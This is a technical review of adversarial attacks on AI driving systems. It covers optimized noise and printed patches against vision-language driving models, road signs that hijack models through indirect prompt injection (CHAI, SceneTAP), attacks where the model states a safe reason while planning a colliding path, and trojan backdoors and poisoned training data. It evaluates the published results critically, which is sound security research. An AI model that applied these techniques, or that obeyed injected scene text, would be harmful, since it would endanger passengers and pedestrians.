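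In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) find that research on attacks against driving policies trained by reinforcement learning relies largely on simulators, that only a minority of the attacks are black-box, and that hardly anyone has examined whether they could run fast enough for a moving car.

### Are reinforcement-learned policies more fragile?

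The collision rates above 90% don't show that reinforcement learning produces unusually fragile drivers. Fan, Lei and colleagues attacked only reinforcement-learned agents, and they changed a list of 26 numbers. Most attacks on imitation-learned policies change images, and they use different simulators, budgets and definitions of success, so their rates don't provide a baseline.

The painted-line test by Boloor and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing reinforcement-learned and imitation-learned policies under attack. Their reinforcement-learned agent committed more infractions, but it also drove worse without an attack, so the extra infractions don't show that it was more vulnerable.

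Theory doesn't settle the question either. Reinforcement learning lets an agent experience its own mistakes, which should help it recover from a push that would take a behavior-cloned policy outside its training data. But an agent trained on exact simulator data has no reason to leave a margin for false observations, as the grid example shows. A network that imitated that agent perfectly would have the same weakness.

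To test fairly whether the training method affects vulnerability to attack, a researcher would train one agent by reinforcement learning, train a second network of the same design to imitate it, and check that both drive equally well without an attack. They would then train a separate adversary against each, with the same limit on changes to the observations. Any difference in collision rates under attack would come from the training method.

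## Image patches and perturbations against vision-language driving models

Reinforcement-learned agents map observations directly to actions. A vision-language driving model also receives a text instruction, and it can output a sentence, a planned path or both. An attacker who alters the image therefore has to get the same result for any instruction. An attack can also change the sentence without changing how the car drives.

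### From images and a question to a decision

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, divide such a model into three parts. A vision encoder $f_v$ converts the camera images $x_v$ into a form that a language model can process, and a tokenizer $f_t$ does the same for the instruction $x_t$. The language model $f_l$ then combines the two and produces output tokens:

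$$o=f_l\big(f_v(x_v),f_t(x_t)\big)$$

The last part decodes $o$ into text for question answering, and an adapter turns $o$ into waypoints for driving.

Researchers have mostly attacked three open models. Dolphins answers questions about short driving videos, DriveLM answers questions about single images, and LMDrive drives in CARLA. Only LMDrive has a closed-loop score, so "attack success" on the other two means that their answers got worse.

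A passenger can phrase the same instruction as "turn left at the intersection" or "turn left ahead", and noise optimized for one phrasing may fail on the other. The view also changes from frame to frame, as it does for every attack on a moving car.

### ADvLM: one noise pattern for many wordings

*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADvLM, an attack designed for both problems. The attacker needs the model's weights and adds noise to the images after the camera has recorded them.

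GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, first rewrites each instruction in several ways. The program keeps the rewrites with low semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies. It is also supposed to favor different wordings, but the published formula adds the distance between the wordings to a score that the program minimizes. Unless the weight on that distance is negative, this favors rewrites that stay close to the original.

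The program then chooses key frames from the video. It starts with the first frame and repeatedly adds the one whose attention map (a map of the image regions that most influence the output) differs most from the average of the frames already chosen. Finally, it optimizes one noise pattern $\delta$ over all key frames $\tilde V$ and all wordings $\tilde T$, so that the wrong response $y^*$ becomes likely:

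$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{v\in\tilde V}\ \sum_{t\in\tilde T}\log p\big(y^*\mid v+\delta,\ t\big)$$

A second term does the same for views with a shifted perspective. The noise can change each pixel by up to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 of 255 brightness levels, three times the common limit.

The best evidence that wording matters comes from DriveLM, where Zhang and colleagues tested each case with one, three or five wordings and averaged the results. The score combines accuracy, similarity to the reference answer and ratings by ChatGPT.

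| Wordings per case | Score without attack | Drop under PGD | Drop under ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.55 | 14.06 | 16.97 |
| 3 | 56.79 | 7.65 | 11.01 |
| 5 | 57.16 | 1.67 | 6.62 |

With five wordings of the question, ordinary PGD lost 88% of its effect, and ADvLM, which was designed to withstand rephrasing, lost 61%. Optimizing over many wordings clearly helps the attacker but only partly protects the attack from rephrasing.

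The evidence for key frames is weaker. On Dolphins, which processes video, ADvLM lowered the score from 42.63 to 32.99, and PGD lowered it to 33.60. In a separate test of the number of key frames, the score was 39.54 with the chosen value of six, 42.31 with four and 41.67 with eight. Because the benefit nearly disappears with four or eight frames, it may be partly due to chance.

LMDrive processes single images, so the attack used only one key frame in the closed-loop test. Over five runs, it raised CARLA's figure for collisions with vehicles from 0.83 to 2.95, while PGD raised it to 1.45. It raised the figure for leaving the road from 1.44 to 5.19, about the same as PGD did. Zhang and colleagues tested black-box transfer only in open loop. Noise generated on Dolphins lowered DriveLM's score by 7.49 points, less than half of the white-box drop, and noise generated on DriveLM lowered Dolphins'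 score by 3.09.

The group then ran Dolphins on a real vehicle with a PIXLOOP-Hooke chassis and gave it the instruction "go straight". The vehicle left its route in 7 of 10 runs with the attack and in none of 10 without it. In two of the seven deviations, it issued a warning and braked within half a second. The test shows that wrong model outputs can steer a real vehicle off course, but because the group added the noise to the camera images digitally, it doesn't show that someone beside the road could cause those outputs.

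### CAD: an attack without access to the model

Several of the same researchers developed CAD (Cascading Adversarial Disruption), which Wang and colleagues present as the first black-box attack designed for these models. CAD optimizes its noise on CLIP, a public model trained to give images and matching texts similar representations, and relies on that noise transferring to the target model. The attacker neither sees the target's weights nor queries it.

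The first part of CAD builds a false explanation backward from a wrong driving action. It prompts GPT-4o for a wrong prediction that could have led to the action, then for a wrong perception that could have led to that prediction. CAD joins the answers into one text and alters the image to bring its CLIP representation closer to the text's.

The second part uses two short descriptions, "A safe driving scenario" and "An unsafe driving scenario". CLIP estimates which one fits the clean image better, and the noise pushes the estimate toward the other one. A dangerous scene thus becomes safer in CLIP's representation, and a safe scene more dangerous. The third part simply makes the features of the altered image as different as possible from those of the original. The full objective is

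$$\min_\delta\ 0.75\,L_{chain}+0.05\,L_{scene}+0.75\,L_{diff}$$

for the false explanation, the flipped safety estimate and the feature difference, in that order.

On Dolphins, CAD lowered the score from 44.88 to 34.67, and ADvLM's noise, transferred from another model, lowered it to 38.53. GPT-4o's score on the same questions fell from 47.61 to 33.90. The result on DriveLM is less convincing because the overall score fell from 53.55 to 46.32 but accuracy stayed at 70.00. The drop came mainly from measures of how closely the wording matched the reference.

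In CARLA, CAD lowered LMDrive's driving score from 49.29 to 39.99, averaged over three runs. LMDrive completed only 59% of its routes without an attack and 55% under CAD, so most of the loss came from additional violations. Transferred ADvLM noise lowered the driving score only to 46.99, so the large collision increases in ADvLM's own test depended on access to LMDrive's weights.

Wang and colleagues also tested printed patches on two small robot vehicles, JetBot and LIMO. Dolphins produced commands such as "keep going straight", which the language model LLaMA translated into wheel speeds. They photographed a stop sign and another small vehicle on their track, optimized a patch for each, then printed the patches and stuck them on. The robots completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, and 2 of 18 when there were.

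A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. But the group didn't test a patch with a random pattern, so the patch may have worked just by covering part of the stop sign. They also took the background photographs on the track where they later ran the test, so the result may not carry over to other places.

### Painting a whole car

An attack can handle changing questions by optimizing over many wordings or by targeting the vision encoder. The encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with the text, so an attack that distorts the encoder's output doesn't depend on the question. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to design a paint pattern for a car's entire surface.

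A differentiable renderer draws a 3D car painted with the pattern and supplies gradients for the paint. The program compares the features of the painted and the normal car in the vision encoder and in the projector (the layers that pass the encoder's output to the language model). It then changes the pattern to make the features that already differ most even less similar. To make the pattern work from different positions, the training uses 6,000 CARLA images from distances of 5 and 10 m, rescaled to imitate other distances. It also uses three times as many images from the camera angle at which the attack worked worst.

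The main target was Dolphins. The painted car caused wrong answers to 78% of planning questions, 56% of prediction questions and 28% of perception questions, while a random pattern caused none. Paint designed to fool object detectors caused wrong answers to only 14 to 36% of the planning questions, so disturbing the features seems to work better than attacking object detection.

Kong and colleagues tested only rendered images and acknowledge that the attack works mainly with white-box access. The success rate also fell from 78% at 5 m to 56% at 10 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 m in 0.7 seconds and needs more than that distance to stop, so a wrong answer that appears only at 10 m would often come too late to affect the driving. They tested camera angles of 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees, and the attack weakened at smaller angles. A windshield camera sees the car ahead from almost horizontal, which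 is outside that range.

### The same patch test on three architectures

ADvLM, CAD and the camouflage attack were tested in different ways, so their results don't show whether some designs are more robust than others. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in the same two CARLA scenes. The three models connect vision to language differently. Dolphins' language model attends to the visual features directly, OmniDrive passes them through a small projection network, and LeapVAD lists critical objects before making a decision.

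In the first scene, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and the patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the second, the car drives at 85 km/h next to a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

The attacker uses natural evolution strategies, a search method that needs no gradients from the model. In each round, the program adds a random change $\epsilon_i$ to the patch $\theta$, subtracts the same change and compares the two results:

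$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)-J(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i)\big]\epsilon_i$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is in meaning from the attacker's target sentence, $N$ is 20, and $\sigma$ is the size of the change. Fernandez and colleagues count about 6,000 queries per patch over 150 rounds. But they evaluate each candidate under five random changes of position, brightness and contrast, so the real number is probably closer to 30,000.

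The table shows the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action and the share in which its description mentioned the pedestrian or the barrier.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crosswalk | Unsafe advice, highway | Pedestrian mentioned, clean → patch | Barrier mentioned, clean → patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3 → 21.2% | 88.5 → 47.9% |
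| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7 → 34.8% | 91.2 → 58.3% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6 → 48.2% | 87.4 → 52.1% |

All three models were vulnerable, but the results don't support ranking them. The combined attack success rates of 73.5 to 76.0% are within about one margin of error of each other. OmniDrive has the lowest combined rate but is the most vulnerable between 10 and 25 m in the analysis by distance. That analysis describes LeapVAD as the most robust, although LeapVAD gave the most unsafe advice on the highway.

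The unsafe advice lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, sampled every half second, which would defeat a filter that requires three to five frames to agree. However, the billboard is visible from 80 m away, and a car at 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, which allows only seven frames. The average of 7.8 frames reported for LeapVAD on the highway can't be right unless the sampling differed from the description. The study counts recommendations, not collisions, so it's unclear how often the advice would have led to a crash.

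### How far a patch transfers

An attacker usually won't know which model a passing car uses. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three patches, each made for a different model, on all three models. The table gives the success rates in the crosswalk scene.

| Patch made for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
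|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The patches transferred well, with a success rate of at least 58% on models they were not made for. The rates were slightly higher on the highway. A single patch optimized on all three models at once succeeded in 63.5 to 69.8% of frames. By comparison, DERAIL's noise hardly transferred between planners with different image backbones.

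The group measures transfer as the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original one:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{ASR_{ij}}{ASR_{ii}}$$

For the patch from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, this gives 72.1 / 71.7 = 1.01, but the paper lists 0.85 because it divides by OmniDrive's own 84.4% instead. The highway table contains the same error. Fernandez and colleagues write that OmniDrive's different vision encoder, EVA-CLIP, partly isolates it from transferred attacks, but with the corrected values OmniDrive has the highest average incoming transfer rate of the three models, at 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD.

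The ratio also overstates how well weak patches transfer, because a low success rate on their own model makes the denominator small. LeapVAD's patches transferred best by this measure and had the lowest success rate on their own model. The group attributes 77 to 82% of the vulnerability to the vision encoder. This is plausible, since all three encoders had similar image-text training, but the models also differ in language model and design, and three models are too few to separate the causes.

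The two papers also report different rates of unsafe advice from OmniDrive in the same crosswalk scene with the same optimization settings, 71.8% of frames in one and 84.4% in the other.

### Attacking the coherence between frames

Models that process video combine information from several frames, for example to tell whether a pedestrian is crossing or has already crossed. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack that aims to disrupt this process. The attacker uses surrogate models and never queries the target.

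In the spatial stage, the program generates several captions for a video and selects the 60 frames that match them best. An object detector finds the cars and people, and the program adds noise only to those areas so that the image no longer matches its captions. In the temporal stage, the program compares the detector's boxes in neighboring frames to find movement, then adds noise there to make the frames' features less similar.

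The first two columns below are from 800 videos of the BDD100K driving dataset and the last two from 85 nuScenes scenes.

| Model | BDD100K, spatial only | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, spatial only | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71% | 57.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

The temporal stage made the attack much stronger on Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, which are general video models. On Dolphins, the only one of the three models trained for driving, it had no effect on BDD100K and a modest effect on nuScenes. The temporal stage also adds noise on top of the first stage's, so the altered frames look less like the originals. Bin Jahlan and colleagues didn't compare it with a purely spatial attack that uses the same total amount of noise, so the gain may come partly from the extra noise.

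An attack counts as successful here if the model's description shares less than half of its words with the earlier one, which is a poor measure of danger. In the camouflage study, a random paint pattern lowered the average word-based similarity from 1.0 to 0.60, but GPT-4 still rated the answers 8.2 out of 10 on average. The measure may also explain some of Dolphins' apparent robustness, because the model's example answers begin with almost the same words before and after the attack, and a model that reuses phrases will more often stay above the threshold. The study didn't test any driving decisions.

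### Corrupted text and reasoning on Alpamayo

Attacks on a model's text input can also show how closely its stated reason follows its path. Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested this on Alpamayo by checking whether the reason and the path change together when the instruction contains errors.

A language model compares reasons by splitting each one into four fields: the object that matters, its relation to the car, the implied risk and the planned action. It then rates how much each field has changed. The evaluation also counted two structural failures. In a slowdown, the reasoning becomes much longer, which delays the car's reaction. In a denial of service, the driving model produces no reasoning.

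On 195 recorded samples, the attack changed at least one chosen field of Alpamayo 1's reasoning in 76 to 89% of cases, depending on the field. The 89% comes from the open-loop search, although the paper's abstract places it next to a closed-loop figure. In closed-loop simulation, up to 62% of attacks on the meaning of the reasoning succeeded. Collisions, off-road driving and wrong-lane driving also increased.

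Speech recognition in a noisy car could introduce some of the random errors used in the closed-loop test, though it's less likely to scramble word order. Alpamayo 1.5, which adds reinforcement learning, was more robust in normal driving, but successful attacks could make its driving more dangerous. A simple rule-based filter on the text greatly reduced the problem.

The most important finding for safety is the weak correlation between changes in the reasoning and changes in the path. The stated reason often changed without a matching change in the path, and the path sometimes changed a lot with little change in the reason.

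### When the reason stays the same and the path changes

*Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses white-box access to alter Alpamayo's camera images so that the model plans a dangerous path but gives the same reason for it. In 52.6% of 154 driving scenes, the new path led to a collision that the original path avoided, and the stated reason was the same word for word. The share was 35.1% when the changes were confined to a patch in the front camera's image. An attack that aimed only to change the path caused such a collision without changing the stated reason in 4.55% of scenes.

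Feng and colleagues made all changes digitally and compared each plan with recorded traffic, so the percentages don't predict crash rates. But they do show that a monitor reading only the text would have had the same evidence for the safe plan and the dangerous one.

Even without an attack, the reasons are a limited guide to how the car will drive. The group collected 1,181 clips and found only 258 different reasons. For 36.9% of the clips, the same reason also appeared with the opposite outcome, where one car stopped within 6.4 seconds and another didn't. The most common reason, to keep distance to the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips with planned paths from 10 to 208 m long, which correspond to average speeds of 6 to 117 km/h.

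The group also asked a language model to predict from the reason alone whether the car would stop, and it was right for 84.3% of the clips. Only 24.5% of the planned paths ended in a stop, so always predicting that the car would continue would have been right for 75.5%. The text contains information about the path, but much less than the 84.3% suggests.

Such a mismatch is possible because Alpamayo computes the path from detailed internal states, while the reason is a short sentence. Many internal states lead to the same sentence, and some of them lead to different paths. LeapVAD showed a related mismatch in the highway patch results, where it recommended turning right in 81.7% of frames and mentioned the barrier in 52.1%. If both figures cover the same frames, then in at least a third of them it mentioned the barrier and recommended driving toward it.

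A monitor could compare the stated reason with the path and raise an alarm if, for example, the text says to stop and the path continues. This would catch some of the attacks by Feng and colleagues, because their example of an unchanged reason is an instruction to stop. It wouldn't help with a reason such as keeping distance, which fits almost any speed. There, the monitor has to check the path against the positions of other vehicles, taken from a source that the altered images don't also corrupt.

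## Written signs that the model takes as commands

A written sign influences the model through its meaning, so the attacker can use ordinary words, and a model that reads well may be more vulnerable than one that reads badly. The patches that made vision-language models recommend driving into a barrier worked differently. An optimizer had fitted their pixels to the models' responses, so they meant nothing to a person.

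### Text as information and text as instruction

A vision-language model processes image tokens together with the tokens of its instruction. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* that training uses the same next-token objective for both, which blurs the boundary between words in the prompt and words in the picture.

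Text in a scene can mislead a model as information, for example when a false label makes the model misidentify an object. Researchers first described this typographic attack in CLIP. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a benchmark of 99 vision-language models found an average accuracy drop of 26%.

Text can also act as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't change the task instruction but places hostile text in the data the model receives. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) explains this with the example of a notice on a wall. The attack works because language models can't reliably tell data from instructions, a weakness that *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) also describes in robots.

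Deciding which text to treat as a command is harder for a car than for a chatbot, because a car has to obey some of the text it sees. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples, both made by editing photographs of streets. In one, the user told the model to drive ahead, but it turned right, following the text on a billboard advertisement. In the other, it drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. A model that ignored all text would avoid the first error but would still drive past the "Road Closed" sign.

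Signs can't mislead a policy that doesn't respond to them. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that most of the CARLA agents they considered for the shirt attack ignore stop signs because the CARLA competition penalizes this only lightly.

### False answers written into the scene

Early typographic attacks on driving models targeted question answering. Chung and colleagues gave a language model a question and its correct answer and asked for a wrong answer of at most ten words. Their program wrote this answer into the image, either on the background or on a car or person that an object detector found. Some versions combined false answers to several questions, and some added a keyword that presented the text as the answer.

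The group tested four open models (Qwen-VL, Imp, VILA and LLaVA) on 1,000 questions about real traffic from the LingoQA dataset and more than 300 questions about simulated images. On LingoQA, 32 to 52% of the answers under attack exactly matched those given without an attack. On the simulated counting questions, 39 to 49% matched when the image contained one false answer, and only 1 to 4% when it contained several. Adding the keyword weakened the combined attack on counting questions, raising matches to 7–14%, but strengthened it on questions about particular objects.

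In a comparison of how well attacks transfer between models, 7% of answers stayed the same with written text, compared with 35 to 37% with noise computed on other models. The tables include no test with harmless text of the same size, so some answers may have changed because the writing covered part of the scene. The traffic signs and billboards in the paper are edited images, which Chung and colleagues call "toy experiments". In one, Qwen-VL gave dangerous advice, then reconsidered it while reasoning about the risks.

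Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, tried to make the text look as if it belonged in the scene. GPT-4o receives the image, the question and the correct answer. It chooses a plausible wrong answer of one to three words and a surface near the object the question is about, where text had the strongest effect in preliminary tests. It then reviews its plan, and a diffusion model paints the words into the image.

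On LingoQA, SceneTAP raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 47.1% without an attack to 73.4%. Placing a false answer in the center of the image raised it only to 50.9%. The initial 47.1% must be ordinary wrong answers, so SceneTAP added 26 percentage points and eliminated about half of the model's correct answers. The group also printed the text for four real scenes, photographed the scenes again and misled the models, but four cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

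SceneTAP needs a new plan for every image and question, but a sign beside a road has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

### How CHAI searches for a sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, look for a single sign that works across many images. The name stands for command hijacking against embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a vehicle or robot. The attacker can query the target model and knows its prompt, but not its weights. If $f$ is the model, $p$ its prompt, $g$ a function that draws a sign with properties $\pi$ into image $I_i$, and $y_i^t$ the answer that the attacker wants, the search solves

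$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(p,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i^t\big]$$

Each image contributes one if the model gives the wanted answer and zero otherwise, so there is no gradient to follow. The number of possible phrases is also practically unlimited. CHAI therefore splits the search in two:

1. **Wording.** A second language model receives a description of the task, the target's prompt and a length limit, and proposes a short phrase. The program draws the phrase in plain, high-contrast colors, queries the target and reports the result back to the second model, which proposes another. This produces a list of ten phrases.
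2. **Appearance.** The program samples combinations of phrase and colors from a probability distribution, tests them and keeps the best. It then shifts the distribution toward those and samples again.

In the main experiments, CHAI searched only over phrases and colors, which kept down the number of queries, although the paper's introduction also lists font, size and placement as things it optimizes, and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) mentions location, color and size. A separate version with access to the model's weights also moved, rotated and resized the text, but did about as well as the main one.

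### Photographs, simulators and a small car

Burbano and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For driving, they used these general models instead of one trained for driving, giving them DriveLM's chain of questions and asking for an action. The two drone tasks were choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing and finding a particular police car with a tracking system called CloudTrack.

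The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer without a sign and with one. The first three rows cover images that the search had not used.

| Task | What the model saw | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving decision | Recorded nuScenes photos, sign added digitally | 2.1 → 81.9% | 33.1 → 51.3% |
| Drone landing | Simulated images | 0 → 71.4% | 21.9 → 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | Simulated images | 0 → 91.0% | 15.0 → 66.5% |
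| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Camera photos of a printed sign | 4.3 → 87.8% | 17.4 → 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | Camera photos of a printed sign | 4.3 → 92.5% | 17.4 → 42.1% |

The widely quoted 81.8% is GPT-4o's result on the driving photos used in the search. On the drone images used in the search, its results were 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for tracking. The paper's introduction instead gives 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking. Those two figures don't appear in the paper's results tables, but UC Santa Cruz and The Decoder both repeat them.

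The 81.8% success rate comes from a test on recorded photos, although Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, attributes it to a simulated driving environment. The model chose an action for each photo, and the attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action. No real or simulated car moved. The only closed-loop simulation was a drone landing, in which the sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always landed on the safe roof.

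The test used a real robot car, which stood in a university hallway behind a second robot, so the correct answer was to stop. The attacker wanted it to proceed. The percentages apparently come from scoring the model's answers to photos taken by the car's camera from various positions and in different light, so they are not collision rates. The photos without an attack contained no sign, and Burbano and colleagues didn't test a sign with neutral words, so the results don't separate the effect of the message from the effect of a new object in the scene.

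In the landing task, the universal sign worked better on new images than signs optimized for a single image. Its success rate stayed above 71% on both the images used to optimize it and new ones, while the rate for single-image signs fell from 84.4% to 48.4%. The claim that CHAI is up to ten times as effective as SceneTAP comes from the landing task with GPT-4o, where CHAI succeeded in 72.8% of cases and SceneTAP in 6.3%. On tracking, the rates were 92.0% and 77.0%.

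### Mentioning the pedestrians and turning anyway

In one driving photo, pedestrians are crossing in front of the car. Without a sign, GPT-4o's output was to brake to avoid a collision. With the sign, it still identified the pedestrians, the other vehicles and the traffic signals, but chose to turn left, and its explanation was that the signal and road markings indicated a left turn. In the hallway, its output identified the robot ahead and included a warning that driving forward could cause a collision, but then interpreted the sign to mean that going forward was safe.

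This can happen because DriveLM has separate questions about what is in the scene, what each object will do and which actions are safe. The model generates its final answer from the image and all the text so far, and no step calculates whether the chosen path crosses the pedestrians' path. The sign is further evidence, and probably persuasive, since real signs that permit a movement are usually right.

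If so, the sign worked as information as much as an instruction, because the model took it to mean that the movement was allowed and kept trying to drive safely. The sign that diverted the landing drone claimed that the roof was safe and gave no order, so a filter that looks only for commands would miss it. However, the tests on Alpamayo showed that a model's stated reason can be a poor guide to what determined its action, so these explanations can't settle how the sign worked.

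Burbano and colleagues also argue that step-by-step reasoning makes a model harder to fool with a patch, while a sign misleads the reasoning itself. Their patches, made with access to the model's weights, raised the success rate on the landing task from zero to only 10% when covering 5.5% of the image, and to 40% when covering 64%. But they tested the patches on LLaVA and the signs on two other models. Fernandez and colleagues' patches worked in most frames on models built for driving, so it is unclear which method is stronger.

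### Sensitivity to the model and to color

On the driving photos without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better text recognition. SceneTAP's results on LingoQA fit this explanation, because the attack added 26 points for GPT-4o but only 14 for LLaVA and 9 for MiniGPT-v2. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) also found large differences between models and concluded that no single defense will suit all of them.

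Small changes in appearance mattered too. In one driving scene, GPT-4o ignored a sign in one pair of colors but obeyed it when the same word appeared in another pair. In a test where the attacker always wanted the car to proceed, phrases in plain colors succeeded against GPT-4o in 66% of cases, compared with 84% after the full search. Some of that gain may come from wording, because the plain-color test used every phrase on the list, while the full search could pick the best one. UC Santa Cruz quotes Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, as saying that researchers don't yet understand why such models respond differently.

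An attacker may not need to query the target. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses text selected in advance and reports a success rate of over 80% on an unmanned ground vehicle with a camera.

### Signs and production cars

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, told Ismail that such an attack would matter only if a car relied on a vision-language-action model alone. In Mobileye's design, a separate component checks the route the main system proposes and can switch to a fallback. The company also collects road data from other cars, so it can give less weight to a new sign that other drivers didn't follow.

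In February 2026, a source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car was controlled by a vision-language model alone. XPENG's VLA 2.0 has since gone into mass production as assisted driving, but none of the sign experiments tested it or any other production car.

Radar and lidar can detect a pedestrian whatever is written on a sign, so they should prevent many of the collisions that these attacks aim for. They help less against a false detour that leads the car the wrong way down an empty one-way street. A map could catch that, but the car would then need a way to recognize a real detour that isn't on the map yet.

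### Proposed defenses

Burbano and colleagues propose filters for text in the image or in the model's output, training that makes models resist such signs, and defenses with mathematical guarantees. They did not measure how well any of these work. They reject authentication because it works only if the car knows in advance whom to trust, which is impossible on a public street. They also reject blocking all text, because the car would then ignore a road worker's sign.

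The survey *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025) reports that, outside driving, more informative prompts can greatly reduce typographic attacks. One such prompt tells the model not to let text in the image influence its answer. In a car, that would include the text on road signs. Chung and colleagues suggest removing only non-essential text, but the system would then have to decide which text is essential.

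*If you're waiting for a sign...* presents a framework that decides whether to follow a sign by judging whether its text is relevant and whether following it would be safe. In the paper's two street scenes, the protected model ignored the advertisement and stopped at the closed road. Two edited photos are too few to estimate how often the framework would be right. A useful driving test would put false and genuine signs on the same routes and count errors on both, since a defense that ignores every sign would get a perfect score on false signs alone.

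## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data and rewards

An attacker who can alter the driving network itself can use almost any object as the signal, without needing a persuasive sign or an optimized poster. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) altered a network that steers a car in Udacity's driving simulator. The car then turned right and left the track when a particular picture appeared on a roadside billboard, and drove normally otherwise.

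### The trojaned steering network

The attacker in this experiment has a trained network but none of its training data. Liu and colleagues explain the method with a face-recognition network:

1. The attacker chooses the area of the image that the trigger will occupy.
2. The program picks a neuron inside the network that responds to this area and adjusts the pixels there until the neuron's output is far above normal. In one example, the output rises from 0.1 to 10. The resulting pattern is the trigger.
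3. To replace the missing training data, the program works backward from each possible answer, adjusting an image until the network gives that answer with high confidence.
4. The program retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on pairs of images. One image has no trigger and keeps its normal answer, and its copy has the trigger and the attacker's answer.

An arbitrary logo worked poorly as a trigger because it affected many neurons slightly. Retraining then had to change many weights to amplify the effect, which damaged the network's normal performance.

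The group put a special picture on billboards at several places in the simulator and retrained the driving network to turn slightly right in response. The simulator's steering commands run from −1 to 1. The squared steering error on ordinary test data was 0.018, the same as before the attack, but 0.393 with the billboard in sight. The case study shows the car running off the track but doesn't include how often this happened over repeated drives.

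Adapting a downloaded network to a new task may not remove the backdoor. The group retrained the last two layers of a trojaned age-recognition network to recognize gender. On images with the trigger, it was 56.0% accurate, compared with 74.8% for a clean network retrained the same way. The two networks were almost equally accurate on normal images.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, express the attacker's goals in terms of expected total reward $R$. Let $\pi^*$ be a clean policy, $\tilde\pi$ the backdoored one, $E$ the normal environment and $\tilde E$ the same environment with the trigger:

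$$|R(\pi^*,E)-R(\tilde\pi,E)|<\epsilon_1$$

$$\max\ \big(R(\pi^*,E)-R(\tilde\pi,\tilde E)\big)$$

$$|R(\pi^*,E)-R(\pi^*,\tilde E)|<\epsilon_2$$

The backdoored policy must perform as well as the clean one when the trigger is absent and as badly as possible when it is present. The trigger must also barely affect a clean policy. A DeepBillboard poster would fail this condition because it works on a network nobody has tampered with.

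All three goals are compatible because the trigger is rare in normal driving. The poisoned examples hardly contradict the clean ones, so a large network can fit both. Ordinary test recordings don't contain the trigger, so the backdoored policy gets a normal score.

### Correct actions in altered images

An attacker can poison behavior cloning data by altering only the images and leaving the recorded actions unchanged, a technique called clean-label poisoning. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* with the Car Racing game, in which a policy chooses between gas, brake, left, right and doing nothing. They put a red square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of some of the frames where the expert pressed the gas.

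Anyone checking these frames would find the recorded action correct. But the square appears only with gas, so it predicts gas perfectly and is much easier to learn than the shape of the road. Marking 5% of the gas frames, or 2.31% of the dataset, was enough to plant the backdoor. The table shows averages over ten trained policies.

| Trigger in the training data | Reward without the trigger | Chose gas when the trigger was present |
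|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 30.8% |
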